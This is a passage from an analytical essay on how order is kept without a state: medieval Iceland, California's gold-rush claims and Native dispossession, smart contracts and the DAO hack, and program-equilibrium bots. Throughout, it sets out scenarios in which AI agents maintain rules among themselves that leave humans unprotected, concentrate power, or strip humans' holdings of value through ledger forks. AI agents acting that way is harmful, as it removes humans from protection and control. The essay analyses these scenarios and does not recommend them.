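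These numbers are invented. Each farmer pays 6 in advance for grain that is worth 10 to him, and supplying it properly costs the merchant 3. Each year the merchant has a 10% chance to save that 3 by sending the first farmer worthless grain and a 10% chance to do the same to the second, but he never gets both chances in the same year. Even if the merchant cheats whenever he can, each farmer expects to gain 0.9 × 10 − 6 = 3 a year, so both will keep buying.

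The farmers' only weapon is to buy nothing for a year. With a discount factor of 0.9, a boycott by one farmer costs the merchant 2.7, which is less than the 3 he saves by cheating. A boycott by both costs him 5.4. If P is the price, c the cost of supplying the grain and δ the discount factor, the farmers need each other whenever

δ(P − c) < c < 2δ(P − c).

Most models of reputation assume that everyone agrees on what counts as cheating. In Milgrom and colleagues' model, for example, the judge only has to discover the facts. Hadfield and Weingast instead give each buyer a private standard that nobody else can work out. One farmer may think damp grain breaks the bargain, while the other may care more about late delivery. The second farmer can't tell when the first has been wronged, and the merchant can't predict what would set off a boycott.

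They need one public classification of acts as wrongful or not. In the model it comes from an institution that has no power to punish anyone. Each year goes as follows:

1. Each farmer decides whether to buy, and pays in advance.
2. The merchant learns whether he has a chance to cut costs, and decides whether to take it.
3. Both farmers see what he delivers.
4. A farmer who feels wronged complains in public.
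5. The institution announces whether the delivery was wrongful.
6. If it was, each farmer decides separately whether to boycott the merchant the next year.

Suppose the merchant sends the first farmer bad grain. The second farmer, who cares nothing for the first, would give up a year's trade worth 3 to him by joining a boycott. In return, he can hope the merchant will be afraid to cheat *him* in later years.

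How much that is worth depends on how well the public rules match his own standard. Let r be the fraction of the deliveries he thinks wrongful that the institution would call wrongful too. Working boycotts then save him r × 0.1 × 10 = r a year, which is worth 9r if it starts a year after the boycott. He joins if 9r is at least 3, so the rules must agree with him at least a third of the time. In general, if θ is the yearly chance that the merchant can cheat him and V is the value of good grain, he joins when

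δ/(1 − δ) × rθV ≥ (1 − θ)V − P.

The left side is the value of future protection, and the right side is the profit a farmer gives up during the boycott. He will put up with worse rules if he is more patient or more likely to be cheated.

He must also expect the other farmer to join the boycott. If he thinks there is only an even chance of that, and that a failed boycott would end cooperation for good, his expected benefit halves and the rules must match his standard two-thirds of the time for him to join. If he puts the chance below one-third, he would not join even if the rules always matched his standard.

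It is still unclear why the second farmer would carry out his threat to boycott, since the bad grain has already arrived and a boycott won't change it. Hadfield and Weingast argue that he does it because of what the other players would conclude if he didn't. Only he knows how well the rules suit him, so if he goes on buying, the first farmer and the merchant will infer that the rules no longer serve him and that he will never boycott again. The first farmer then has no reason to boycott alone, the merchant cheats whenever he can, and the second farmer loses his own protection. So he gives up 3 now to preserve a deterrent worth 9r. The disagreement that made a public rule necessary also makes the threat believable, because the others would infer nothing from his buying if they already knew that the rules suited him.

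This makes the arrangement fragile, since one missed boycott can end it. If the rules were ambiguous, the first farmer could not tell whether the second had abandoned them or interpreted them differently. Hadfield and Weingast therefore argue that the classification must be public, clear, stable and general enough to let people predict how new cases will be classified. They say it also needs neutral reasoning, a hearing for the parties, and a recognised authority to settle doubtful points, such as Iceland's Law Speaker.

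In *Law without the State* (2013), the same two scholars use the model to reinterpret Iceland, the medieval merchants and the California gold rush. The model fits Iceland well, which combined elaborate public law with private punishment. It shows that such an order can be stable once people expect it, but not how they come to expect it. It also leaves out some of the reasons Icelanders had to help with punishment, such as a share of the compensation, a claim they had bought or the hope of a favour in return.

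### Whom the rules must protect

In the model, the rules have to satisfy everyone whose help is needed to punish cheating. If either farmer finds the rules useless, he won't boycott the merchant, who will then cheat both farmers. Hadfield and Weingast call this requirement universality.

If a third farmer joins and a boycott by the first two is still enough to deter the merchant, the rules could say that cheating the third farmer is never wrongful, and the first two would enforce them just as willingly. Hadfield and Weingast accept this, and say in a footnote that the rules need to protect only those who are essential to enforcement. Iceland's settlers brought slaves, and the law treated the killing of a slave mainly as a loss to his owner.

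The third farmer is safer if nobody knows which two of the three farmers the merchant will need next year. A boycott by the first two may then not be enough, so the rules must attract all three.

The model allows rules that protect people whose help isn't needed, and a general rule against bad grain may be simpler than one with exceptions. But if the merchant cheated the third farmer, the other two would each have to give up a year's trade to punish him, so they have a reason to leave the third farmer out of the rules.

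Hadfield and Weingast's reasoning also applies to AI agents, though they do not discuss them. If AI agents could punish one another effectively without human help, they could maintain a stable law among themselves that gave humans no protection. If punishment needed human cooperation, perhaps because people ran the power stations that supplied an offender, the rules would have to serve those people well enough to keep them cooperating, but might not have to serve anyone else.

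An agent can also lose its protection even if the rules stay the same and nobody breaks them. Suppose the first farmer grows richer and begins buying two loads of grain a year, while the merchant can still cheat on only one load at a time. The first farmer's boycott now costs the merchant 5.4 by itself. The first farmer therefore no longer needs the second, and the rules can stop protecting the second farmer's interests. This example extends Hadfield and Weingast's model, in which the two buyers are always equal. Iceland's farmers lost protection in a similar way.

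### How the commonwealth ended

In the eleventh and twelfth centuries, chieftains depended heavily on the farmers who followed them. From about 1190, fewer and fewer men held the chieftaincies, and by the 1220s about half a dozen families controlled nearly all of them. These families ruled territories, and a farmer in the middle of one could still have the right to leave his chieftain but would struggle to find another close enough to protect him.

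A victim in the same district had the same trouble finding a buyer for his claim, especially if the ruling family had wronged him. And if a court outlawed a member of that family, only another great family could carry out the sentence, which might mean war. The protections for weaker Icelanders had all depended on many competing chieftains, so they failed together.

The great families fought a civil war for about forty years. King Hákon of Norway took leading chieftains into his service and used them against their rivals. One of them, Gizur Thorvaldsson, helped defeat the Sturlung family in 1238 at Örlygsstaðir, the largest battle ever fought in Iceland. Hákon later made him an earl, and in 1262 Gizur persuaded chieftains to cede their authority to the king. The rest of the country had followed by 1264.

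*The Process of State-Formation in Medieval Iceland* (Jakobsson 2009) looks for the cause of state formation inside Iceland. The church campaigned for peace and social stability, and it separated its own authority from that of the chieftains. It unintentionally made some families and regional networks stronger than others. A new elite then sought control of territory, but this order was unstable because each leading chieftain wanted to become sole ruler.

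Church income may also have helped some chieftains escape competition. A tithe law of the 1090s gave landowners who controlled churches part of a new tax, and this income did not depend on keeping followers satisfied. But most of the concentration came about a century later, so the tithe cannot have been enough on its own.

An encyclopedia article on Knowledge (XXG) suggests that pitched battles and attacks on farmers across whole regions made conflict more dangerous and encouraged chieftains to consolidate. It also mentions population growth and a shortage of resources. The first suggestion fits the model of armed agents, in which higher decisiveness gives more of the prize to whoever is ahead. A minor chieftain can hold his own in a feud between a few dozen men, but not against an army of a thousand. But it is hard to tell whether the larger battles or the consolidation came first, because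 only a chieftain who already controlled a large area could raise an army that size.

Concentration of power, whatever its cause, is the explanation that applies most widely. Iceland had no rule that stopped a successful chieftain from acquiring more chieftaincies, and each purchase or inheritance could be legal. A society of AI agents could respect every holding and keep every contract and still end up with a few agents too strong for the others to punish. Its members would have to stop the accumulation while they could still act together, and they would need a reason to punish an agent that had not yet robbed anyone.

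Norway's part in the collapse applies less to other cases. The king became deeply involved mainly after 1220, by which time a few families already held most of the chieftaincies, so he probably did not cause that concentration. He may well have prolonged the war, and he largely determined how it ended. Without him, one family might have conquered the others, or the fighting might have gone on. AI agents with no power outside their group would face only those two possibilities.

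Durrenberger (1988) gives a different reason for the submission. When the chieftains ceded their authority, they demanded that Norway send trading ships to Iceland. They needed foreign luxuries to maintain their rank, and Durrenberger argues that they had to give up their independence to get them. He sees the underlying problem as "stratification without a state", meaning that Iceland had an upper class but no government to keep it in place. Its members preferred a king to losing their position. The need for luxuries helps to explain why the leading families accepted a foreign ruler, though not why so few families had come to hold the chieftaincies. An outsider that controlled something every AI agent needed, such as advanced chips, might gain similar power over the agents without conquering them.

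## The American West: claims secure among settlers, land taken from Native nations

Unlike the Icelanders, the miners who rushed to California in 1849 had no courts or Law Speaker, and they had to work out rules for dividing gold-bearing land among strangers. James Marshall had found gold at a sawmill on 24 January 1848, while American troops were occupying the territory, and Mexico ceded it to the United States nine days later. The military governor, Colonel Richard Mason, then abolished the Mexican rules for acquiring mines without replacing them. His soldiers earned $7 a month, and many deserted to dig for gold. Until 1866 the miners were legally trespassers on federal land (Umbeck, *The California Gold Rush*, 1977), but the government left them alone.

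### Claims in the gold fields

In 1848 miners needed few rules, because anyone who disliked a crowded spot could move upstream. Custom protected only the hole a miner was digging, and tools left in it showed that he was coming back. McDowell (2012), in *Gold Rushes Are All the Same*, compares this to a Starbucks customer's right to an armchair, which he keeps during a short absence if he leaves his coat on the seat.

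By the end of 1849 California had about 107,000 people, and good ground was scarce. In one new camp, two miners dug so close together that they quarrelled over how much land each could have. Their friends called a meeting, which elected a chairman, marked out a district about three miles long and two wide, and fixed the size of a claim. Miners held such meetings all over the gold fields. Umbeck collected nearly 200 of the resulting codes, all adopted by majority vote.

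The first codes allowed claims of 10 to 15 feet square, and later codes often allowed larger ones. The code at Jackass Gulch allowed 100 feet square and left disputes to a jury of five. A miner there lost his claim if he stayed away for five days when there was enough water to work it, unless he was ill or had another good excuse. Miners helped a neighbour keep intruders off his claim only if he obeyed the rules.

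Umbeck argued that the size of a claim matched what a miner would have ended up with by fighting. In a simple example, two equally strong miners divide 30 feet of riverbank. A miner's first foot is worth 20 days' work to him, his second 19 and so on, because he will get to each further foot later. If one miner has 20 feet and the other has 10, the miner with 10 would gain 10 days' work from an eleventh foot, while the other would lose only 1 by giving up his twentieth. The miner with 10 will fight harder. At 15 feet each, an attacker would gain only 5 days' work from another foot and its owner would lose 6, so neither has a reason to attack. They may as well agree to that split without fighting.

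The miners hold equal shares only because they fight equally well. If one could fight three times as effectively as the other, he could keep taking ground until he had 18 feet and the other had 12.

Umbeck explained majority rule in a similar way. If miners were about equally good with guns, the larger side would win a fight, so a vote gave the same result without bloodshed. On one crowded river bar, newcomers without claims outnumbered the claim holders and voted to cut every claim to 40 feet, and the holders had to accept it.

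McDowell reports that Americans almost never fought one another over claims, which is consistent with Umbeck's view that miners would agree instead of fighting. Her more serious objection is that a miner in a gunfight risks his life, not a few days' digging, so he can't weigh fighting against time spent mining. Without that comparison, Umbeck's theory cannot predict one claim size over another. It is also unclear how well armed the miners were. Umbeck writes that nearly all of them carried guns, but Lavoie, in *A Court of the People*, says that most left their firearms in San Francisco to lighten their loads.

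Richard Zerbe and Leigh Anderson gave culture a larger role and thought that shared ideas about fairness and majority rule served as focal points. McDowell answers that fairness is too vague to determine a system of property, since the same Americans had considered quite different rules fair back east. She traces the codes to the customs of 1848. She also finds similar claims in recent gold rushes in Africa, South America and Southeast Asia, among miners who knew nothing about California. Those rushes also involve little violence, except between miners of different tribes or ethnic groups.

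A miner's claim was less secure than a farm or a house. Clay and Wright (2012) studied 52 mining codes from 1850 to 1852 in *Gold Rush Legacy*. All 52 limited the size of claims and 42 required holders to work them, but only 24 included a procedure for settling disputes. In one code from 1851, seven of the nine articles restricted what claim holders could do.

Clay and Wright (2004) argue in *Order Without Law?* that miners were racing to find a small number of rich deposits. Most claims turned out to be poor, so miners kept searching even while they dug. They usually got a claim by taking over one whose holder seemed to have abandoned it, which they called claim-jumping. The codes permitted this because men without claims could vote at the meetings and had no reason to let early arrivals keep the whole district. Miners argued constantly over what counted as work and who had a good excuse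 for stopping, and Clay and Wright describe "chronic insecurity and litigation".

Umbeck has evidence that claims still had value. Miners spent hundreds of thousands of dollars on ditches and sluices that might not pay off for months or years, and buyers paid thousands of dollars for the richer claims. When the federal government began offering full legal title in 1866, few miners bothered to apply. The two accounts are compatible if a miner could count on keeping his claim while he worked it but not for long after he stopped.

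Clay and Wright also discuss McDowell's suggestion that miners accepted these rules because each could as easily imagine himself jumping a claim as defending one. An AI agent that was sure it would never need to take over another's claim would lack that reason to compromise.

### Outsiders in the mines

American miners did not offer everyone the same terms. Eight of the 52 codes restricted foreign miners, and McDowell reports that Americans drove out other ethnic groups by force. In April 1850, the California legislature imposed a tax of $20 a month on every miner who was not a citizen. After merchants and newspaper editors protested, it repealed the tax in 1851, but brought it back in 1852 at $3 a month. People who profited from the growth of mining evidently gave foreign miners some protection, even though those miners could not vote.

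Native Californians were useful to the miners at first. John Sutter, who owned the sawmill, promised local Native people $200 a year in goods if they left his crops and livestock alone. Other miners hired Native workers to dig, and some traders cheated them by weighing their gold with "ounce" weights that were much heavier than an ounce. According to Umbeck, competition for workers had raised their pay to the equivalent of $20 a day by the autumn of 1848, about what white miners earned. The following year, tens of thousands of newcomers arrived who could dig for themselves and wanted the land.

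The historian Benjamin Madley estimates that California's Native population fell from about 150,000 in 1846 to about 30,000 in 1870. Disease, hunger and forced labour killed many. He estimates that non-Natives killed about 9,500 to 16,000 Native people from 1846 to 1873.

Officials left miners to enforce their claims against one another but helped them against Native people. Umbeck found no sign that federal troops interfered with the miners before 1866, and says the troops served only to protect civilians from hostile Indians. The state reimbursed miners for what he describes as the expense of defending themselves against Indians.

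In 1851, federal negotiators signed 18 treaties with more than 100 California nations. The nations gave up about 66 million acres and were to keep about 8.5 million. The Senate rejected the treaties, so the nations lost the land without getting the promised reservations. Senator John Weller of California explained that the reservations included mineral land. Once digging there became profitable, he said, white miners would move in, and the whole army could not get them out.

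The mining codes therefore divided up land that its Native owners had never ceded in a valid treaty. Miners did not need Native Californians' help to enforce claims against one another, and in Hadfield and Weingast's model of collective punishment, rules can be stable without protecting people whose help isn't needed.

### When buying land was cheaper than taking it

The United States had not always treated Native nations this way. In its early years, it had little money and a small army, and the nations on its borders could do it serious harm. In 1792, Thomas Jefferson, then secretary of state, wrote that it was more just and less expensive to send soldiers against settlers who intruded on Native land than to fight the war the intruders would start.

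In *Raid or Trade?*, Anderson and McChesney (1994) ask why Americans later moved from negotiation to war, and why two sides that both prefer a settlement would fight. The invented figures below show how the main influences work together.

A group of settlers wants land worth 100 both to them and to the nation living on it. The settlers have an 80% chance of winning a war, which would cost them 30 and the nation 10. They can expect 80 − 30 = 50 from fighting, so they would rather buy the land at any price below 50. The nation can expect 20 − 10 = 10, so it would rather sell at any price above 10 than fight. The gap between the two prices is 40, the combined cost of the war.

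Now suppose a federal army does the fighting, and taxpayers elsewhere pay all but 5 of the settlers' costs. The settlers can expect 75 from war, so they will pay at most 25. A deal is still possible, but there is less room for error. If the nation wrongly believes it has an even chance of winning, it will ask for at least 40.

| Who pays for the settlers' war | What the nation thinks its chances are | Most the settlers will pay | Least the nation will accept |
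|---|---|---|---|
| Settlers | 20% | 50 | 10 |
| Settlers | 50% | 50 | 40 |
| Mostly taxpayers | 20% | 25 | 10 |
| Mostly taxpayers | 50% | 25 | 40 |

Only the last case leads to war, because the two sides disagree about their strength and somebody else pays for the settlers' wars. If the settlers paid for the wars themselves, the two sides could still agree on a price despite the disagreement.

Negotiation also has costs. Somebody must find out who can speak for the nation, agree on a boundary and keep trespassers off the land that isn't for sale. If this costs 20, a deal is still worthwhile when the settlers would pay for the war, because it saves the two parties 40, but not when taxpayers would pay, because the two parties then save only 15. An AI agent that attacked others with computing power its owner paid for would have the same reason to fight too readily.

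The historical record broadly fits. A summary by the International Center for Law & Economics, also titled *Raid or Trade?*, reports that treaties were frequent and battles rare until about 1830. Reason's *The War-Treaty Ratio* relays the comparison by decade:

- From 1790 to 1840, the number of treaties far exceeded the number of battles in every decade.
- Over the next three decades, there were more battles than treaties.
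- After the army grew during the Civil War, battles became much more common and treaties stopped.

Anderson and McChesney put much of the blame on the standing army. Earlier settlers had usually fought for themselves or relied on local militias, so they had good reason to negotiate, but later settlers could ask Washington for troops. According to The American Conservative's account of the argument, army officers' careers and budgets also depended on continued fighting. The magazine adds as a second cause that many nations on the Great Plains followed the bison herds. Their land claims were therefore harder to define and enforce, which made buying their land more costly.

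These counts can't separate the army's effect from that of other changes in the same decades, such as railways, a much larger settler population and the move onto the Plains. Congress also ended treaty-making in 1871 partly for a reason unconnected with the army, which was that the House of Representatives objected to funding agreements that only the Senate approved. California supports the broader idea that people fight more readily when others bear the cost, but the state's payments to miners show that shifting the cost didn't require a standing army.

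### What a treaty was worth

Counting treaties as peaceful trade also hides how force affected their terms. The United States paid some $800 million for land by the twentieth century, according to the Independent Institute. But Wood (1992), in *The elasticity of force*, developed a theory of how force affects negotiated settlements, tested it on treaties with Native nations, and concluded that the government used its military superiority to lower prices.

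The example above shows how this can happen without any fighting. Suppose the settlers pay for their own war, but their chance of winning rises from 80% to 95%. The most they will pay for the land falls from 50 to 35. The nation would expect to lose 5 in a war, so it would rather give up the land for nothing than fight. If the two sides always settle halfway between their limits, the price falls from 30 to 15. Both sales would be recorded as treaties, although the land is worth 100 to its owners in each case.

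Stronger AI agents could likewise have signed contracts for everything they took from weaker ones, and a society that counted only thefts and attacks would then miss most of the expropriation.

### Whether Cherokee removal paid

The Cherokee Nation had treaties with the United States and productive farms in and around Georgia when prospectors found gold on its land. In 1830, Congress passed the Indian Removal Act, which provided for moving Native nations west of the Mississippi. The Supreme Court held in 1832 that Georgia's laws had no force on Cherokee territory, but the state continued to press for the land. In 1835, a small group of Cherokees signed a removal treaty without the nation's authority, and the Senate ratified it. In 1838, soldiers forced most of the remaining Cherokees to leave for what is now Oklahoma, and thousands died.

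Guive Assadi, in *The case for AI property rights*, argues that Indian removal was a mistake that harmed the United States. His wider argument, from precedent, is that strong agents will not rob a weak group because each would fear being robbed next. He contrasts removal with Jefferson's policy, which encouraged Native people to farm more intensively so that they would need less land and could part with the rest. Assadi blames the policy's abandonment under Andrew Jackson on racist ideology and the government's inability to keep white settlers off Cherokee land. He writes that other Native nations then found American offers harder to take seriously, which worsened the Indian Wars.

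The mechanism is plausible, because a government that breaks its treaties gives other nations less reason to sign new ones, but Assadi offers no data. Battles did begin to outnumber treaties soon after removal, but Anderson and McChesney's explanation predicts much the same timing. Other Native nations kept signing treaties for another three decades. Some may have trusted the government, but others may have thought a bad treaty was better than a war they would lose.

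Even if removal harmed Americans as a whole more than it helped them, the harm and the benefits went to different people. Settlers in Georgia got the farms and the gold. Taxpayers, soldiers and later settlers further west bore most of the burden of any wars that followed. Georgia's settlers had little reason to care about the country's reputation among nations they would never deal with.

The damage Assadi describes, which comes from other Native nations trusting the United States less, is also not enough to support his argument from precedent. It would not deter the strong from robbing the weak unless the robbery also made the strong less secure against *one another*.

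### Whether settlers' own property became less safe

The miners give little sign of that. They bought, sold and invested in claims while Californians were killing and dispossessing Native people. Federal mining laws of 1866, 1870 and 1872 then largely confirmed the miners' rules. Claims were insecure in some ways, but Clay and Wright trace this to the race for gold.

Ownership of farmland, by contrast, was disputed. The Spanish and Mexican governments had granted about 750 ranches in California, covering more than 12 million acres of its best land. The United States promised in the 1848 peace treaty to respect property in the land it acquired, but owners still had to prove their titles, which took 17 years on average. *Anarchy, Property Rights, and Violence* (Clay 2005) describes how squatters moved onto the ranches in the meantime, hoping the courts would reject the grants so they could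 buy the land cheaply from the government.

Evicting squatters was expensive and uncertain. One judge ruled against the owner in 10 of 47 cases. In Santa Cruz County, an owner sued squatters who had cut his hay and built houses in his meadow, but every juror belonged to the Squatters' League. In 1861, squatters armed with a cannon refused to leave a ranch near San Jose after the US Supreme Court upheld the owner's title. The sheriff's posse deserted him, and the squatters marched through the city.

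Clay attributes this insecurity to the change of government, which left everyone unsure which grants the United States would recognise. The gold rush made it worse by multiplying the number of people who wanted land. She does not connect the insecurity with the dispossession of Native people.

Still, a policy that rewarded intrusion on Native land may also have encouraged intrusion on other settlers' land. Congress had repeatedly let people who settled illegally on public land buy it at a low fixed price, and in 1841 it made this a general right on most surveyed public land. Settlers who moved onto Native land early could hope for the same treatment once the government acquired it, and the squatters on California's ranches had a similar hope. But Cherokee removal cannot have started the habit, because squatting dated back to the original thirteen colonies.

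The ranch owners were also easier targets than most settlers. Their titles came from a defeated government, and people who wanted their land heavily outnumbered them. Some owners were Americans, but their nationality did not protect them when their titles depended on a promise that their neighbours wanted the government to break. One of them, Thomas Larkin, complained in 1851 that nobody could tell how the government would interpret the grants.

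## Contracts enforced by software

A smart contract is a program that holds assets itself and pays them out when the conditions in its code are met. It is meant to work without anyone having to decide what its terms mean, whereas California's ranch owners had to wait for a government to decide what their grants meant.

The program runs on a blockchain, a ledger that many computers each keep a copy of. When someone sends the program an instruction, every computer runs the same code, updates its own copy, and rejects updates that break the ledger's rules. No single operator can change a balance, so a party that regrets a deal cannot take its money back.

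### An escrow between two agents

Suppose agent A wants the two prime factors of a very large number. The factors are worth 150 to A, agent B can find them at a cost of 60, and the price is 100. If A pays first, B can keep the money and do nothing, and if B delivers first, A can take the factors without paying. They will never meet again, so neither has a reputation to protect.

A smart contract can hold the money in the meantime:

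1. A and B read the code and accept it.
2. A deposits 100 in the contract.
3. B finds the factors and sends them to the contract.
4. The contract multiplies them together. If the product is right, it pays B.
5. If no right answer arrives within a week, it returns the money to A.

A gains 50 and B gains 40. The deal works at any discount factor, and B gets paid even if A could win any fight between them, as long as A can't overpower the ledger or rob B afterwards.

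Factoring suits a contract because the answer is hard to find and easy to check. If A had ordered a design for a cooling system, the contract could confirm that a file had arrived but not that the design was good. Requiring A's approval before payment would let A reject a good design and use it anyway. The parties could name an arbitrator, but an arbitrator can take bribes, as the judge can in Milgrom and colleagues' model.

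When the work is a computation, another agent can check it by running it again. In the online discussion thread *ERC-8004: Trustless Agents*, a developer describes a service called AgentChain that relies on this. The worker puts down a deposit and submits a result, and for a limited time anyone can dispute it. A dispute narrows the disagreement to one step of the computation, which takes little computation to check, and the loser forfeits its deposit.

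Somebody still has to look for fakes. Suppose doing the job costs 60, checking it also costs 60, and a watcher who exposes a fake wins B's deposit of 300. Watchers would have nothing to gain from checking if B never faked a result, but without any checks B would gain 60 by faking. In equilibrium, B fakes 20% of jobs and a watcher checks 15%. The watcher then wins an average of 60 per check, which just covers the cost, and B earns 40 on average whether it is honest or not. A deposit of 3,000 would cut the fakes to 2%, but it would also shut out every agent that couldn't afford it.

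The contract cannot directly check events outside the ledger. If A had promised electricity instead of money, the contract would need an oracle, an outside source that reports facts to the ledger. A company that reads the meter, for example, could report whether any power had flowed. If 1,000 depended on the report, a dishonest party would gain by paying the company anything less than 1,000 to lie.

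The contract also controls only what is on the ledger. It can transfer a token that represents a power station, but an agent whose guards hold the station can ignore the transfer. AI agents' land, factories and computing hardware would therefore need some other protection.

Finally, the code covers only what its programmers thought of. If a flood destroyed B's data centre, a court might excuse the delay, but the contract would take B's deposit unless someone had written in an exception for floods. Code can also permit something its programmers never intended.

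### The DAO

The DAO was an investment fund without managers on Ethereum, a blockchain for smart contracts. Investors bought tokens with ether, Ethereum's currency, and voted on which projects to fund. It raised more than $150 million in May 2016 (Morris, 2016, *Blockchain-based Venture Capital Fund Hacked for $60 Million*). The fund's terms made its code the contract, according to IBTimes UK's *Legal experts examine the DAO attack and Ethereum fork*.

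On 17 June 2016, an attacker began draining the fund. Fortune's *Ten years after Ethereum's DAO disaster, it's time to try again* (2026) explains that, because of a bug, the books still showed the money as available after repeated withdrawals. The attacker took about 3.6 million ether, roughly a third of the fund, then worth some $60 million. The code locked the ether in a new contract for about four weeks, which gave everyone else time to respond.

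An open letter soon appeared in the attacker's name. According to CryptoCoinsNews, it thanked The DAO for the "reward", maintained that the contract's terms allowed the withdrawal, and threatened legal action against anyone who tried to reverse it. Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of Ethereum, doubted the letter's signature, so the attacker may not have written it. But whoever wrote it had a point, because if the code is the whole contract, an investor who takes what the code lets him take has broken no term. The other investors had plainly not meant to give their money away, but the code did not record their intentions.

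Volunteers then used the same flaw to move most of the remaining ether, about 8.1 million, out of the attacker's reach, and the software processed their transfers just as it had processed the attacker's. BitMEX's *Revisiting “The DAO”* describes how the rescuers could also have pursued the attacker's share. Each side could have kept blocking the other with cheap automated transactions, and the ether would have stayed stuck until one side gave up.

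The other remedy was a hard fork, a change to the ledger that the old software does not accept. In *To fork or not to fork*, Wilcke (2016) wrote that neither the Ethereum Foundation nor any other single body could decide whether to fork, and turned to the community. In a vote weighted by ether holdings, 87% of the vote supported a fork, but Osterrieder (2025) put the turnout at only 5.5% in lecture slides.

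The fork happened on 20 July. In *Hard Fork Completed*, Buterin (2016) reported that it moved about 12 million ether, including the coins the volunteers had rescued, into a contract that repaid investors. About 85% of miners, the operators whose computers added new entries to the ledger, had joined the fork. A minority kept the old ledger running under the name Ethereum Classic, and on that ledger the attacker still had the ether. In a history on the Ethereum Classic website, the minority recalls that Ethereum had advertised unstoppable applications and describes the vote as "highly questionable".

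### Choosing which ledger to recognise

An anonymous miner's reply to the letter on Reddit used the attacker's own argument against them. Ethereum's code let each miner decide which transactions to include, the miner wrote, so miners could refuse to recognise the attacker's. Final enforcement therefore rested with a coalition of people who chose which ledger to treat as real.

Their choice resembled Myerson's crown game. Coins are worth only what other people will give for them, so each miner and trader wanted to use the ledger that the others would use. The developers may have supplied the focal point, since their updated software followed the new ledger unless a user chose the old one.

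The DAO had attracted nearly 14% of all ether, so the theft victims who benefited from the fork were a large part of the community, not a weak minority. According to Fortune, the theft also left the attacker with enough ether to destabilise the whole system. Someone who lost a few hundred dollars to a similar bug could hardly have expected thousands of strangers to rewrite the ledger. Osterrieder's slides include opponents' warning that one fork would lead to another whenever powerful people lost money.

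A coalition that can return stolen coins can also confiscate honestly earned ones. The victims could keep using the old ledger, as the minority did in 2016, and it would still list all their coins. But those coins would buy only what other people on the old ledger had to sell. If AI agents owned nearly all production and had moved to the new ledger, humans' balances on the old one would lose most of their purchasing power.

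Recent AI systems can find exploitable flaws in smart contracts, so even when software enforces a contract, more capable agents can have an advantage over weaker ones because they are better at reading its code.

### Programs that read one another's code

Two AI agents might not need a ledger if each could read the other's code. In 2004 the computer scientist Moshe Tennenholtz studied games in which each player submits a program that reads the other player's program before choosing an action. The players are in a program equilibrium when neither could do better by submitting a different program.

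The simplest example is a single round of the earlier prisoner's dilemma (3 each if both are honest, 1 each if both cheat, and 5 for a lone cheat and 0 for the victim). Both players submit this program: if the other program's code is identical to mine, be honest; otherwise, cheat. Both programs are honest, and each player gets 3. A player who submitted any other program would be cheated and get at most 1.

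*Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (Barasz, Christiano and colleagues, 2014) calls this program CliqueBot and traces it to work before Tennenholtz's. CliqueBot is fragile because even a stray comment in one copy's code would make the two copies defect against each other, as *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (2016) points out. Groups of agents running slightly different versions would all defect against one another, and an agent that installed an update would no longer cooperate with its old group.

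A program could instead simulate the other to see what it will do. But if both simulate each other, neither finishes. Barasz and colleagues avoid this with FairBot, which is honest if it can prove that the other program will be honest with it, and otherwise cheats. If its proofs are reliable, no other program can exploit it.

It isn't obvious what two FairBots will do, since both being honest and both cheating seem equally consistent. The answer comes from Löb's theorem, a result in logic. If a formal system can prove that "if X has a proof, then X is true", then it can prove X itself. For two FairBots, the argument goes as follows:

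1. Let X be the statement that both FairBots are honest.
2. If X has a proof, each FairBot can find a proof that the other is honest.
3. A FairBot that finds such a proof is honest, so X is true.
4. The system can prove steps 2 and 3, so by Löb's theorem it can prove X.
5. Each FairBot finds the proof and is honest.

The two programs can have different code and even be written in different programming languages. *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* (2025) uses the same proof to show that a pair of FairBots is an equilibrium. A program that replaces one of them can't get 5 from the other, so it can get at most the 3 that a FairBot already gets. Barasz and colleagues add that the result still holds if each program searches only for proofs up to a high enough length limit, though such programs are often very inefficient.

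FairBot is also honest with a program that is honest with everyone, although cheating that program would earn FairBot 5 instead of 3. Barasz and colleagues regard this as a waste and propose PrudentBot, which also requires proof that the other program would cheat a program that always cheats. PrudentBot is honest with copies of itself and with FairBot, but it cheats programs that are honest with everyone, so it would cheat an AI agent designed to keep its word whatever others did.

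Agents that can read each other's code do not need to be patient to cooperate. In the repeated game, a strong agent that would get 2.8 after cooperation collapsed stayed honest only if its discount factor was at least about 0.91. With CliqueBot, it compares 3 from mutual honesty with 2.8 from mutual cheating in the same round, so it is honest at any discount factor. If mutual cheating would bring it more than 3, however, it has no reason to submit such a program.

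The terms can also be lopsided. Barasz and colleagues mention folk theorems for program equilibrium, under which honest trade is only one of many stable outcomes. With the original payoffs, the strong agent might use a program that flips a coin to decide whether to cheat, while the weak agent uses one that is honest. Each program does this only if the other agent uses the agreed program, and otherwise cheats. The strong agent gets 4 on average and the weak one 1.5. The weak agent accepts because refusing would leave it with 1. An agent that could fix its program first and refuse to change it might impose these terms.

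Today's most capable AI systems are poorly suited to these methods because they are neural networks. A network's behaviour depends on billions of numbers set during training, and nobody can generally prove what it will do. Two trustworthy networks that followed FairBot's rule would cheat each other because neither could prove that the other would cooperate. Humans would have the same problem, since they have no source code to show. Humans or AI systems could put a simple, readable program in charge of a deposit, but that program would be a smart contract, with the same limits as any other.

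An agent might also show one program and run another. Special hardware can certify which program is running, but then everyone must trust the hardware's maker. Even verifying the program gives little assurance if its owner has a second system elsewhere that is free to attack. Agents might instead build a new AI together to enforce their agreements, and all of them could inspect it from the start.

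### Names and ratings for AI agents

The standards AI agents have begun to use depend more on reputation than on proof. *ERC-8004* (De Rossi, Crapis and Ellis, 2025) proposed three public registries on a blockchain. The first gives each agent a permanent identity linked to a description of its services. The second collects ratings from its customers, and the third records independent checks of its work. The standard launched on Ethereum's main network on 29 January 2026.

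*Agent-to-Agent Finance* (2026) distinguishes registries like these, which help others decide whether to trust an agent, from x402, a standard that lets the agent pay within an ordinary web request. A record of an x402 payment shows that money moved, but not that the buyer got what it paid for.

Registrations have grown quickly. An updated version of *Web3 x AI Agents* (2025) counted 530,266 of them on 16 blockchains by 1 September 2026. Most may have no working agent behind them. Xiong, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?*, examined the three busiest blockchains up to 13 May and found that roughly 12,000 of 173,473 agents had both a valid description and a declared service.

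| | Ethereum | BNB Smart Chain | Base |
|---|---|---|---|
| Registered agents | 32,343 | 90,145 | 50,985 |
| Share with a valid description and a declared service | 3% | 4% | 15% |
| Ratings | 3,058 | 29,444 | 122,798 |
| Reviewers | 618 | 76 | 3,073 |
| Share of reviewers flagged as coordinated | 73.5% | 59.2% | 90.6% |
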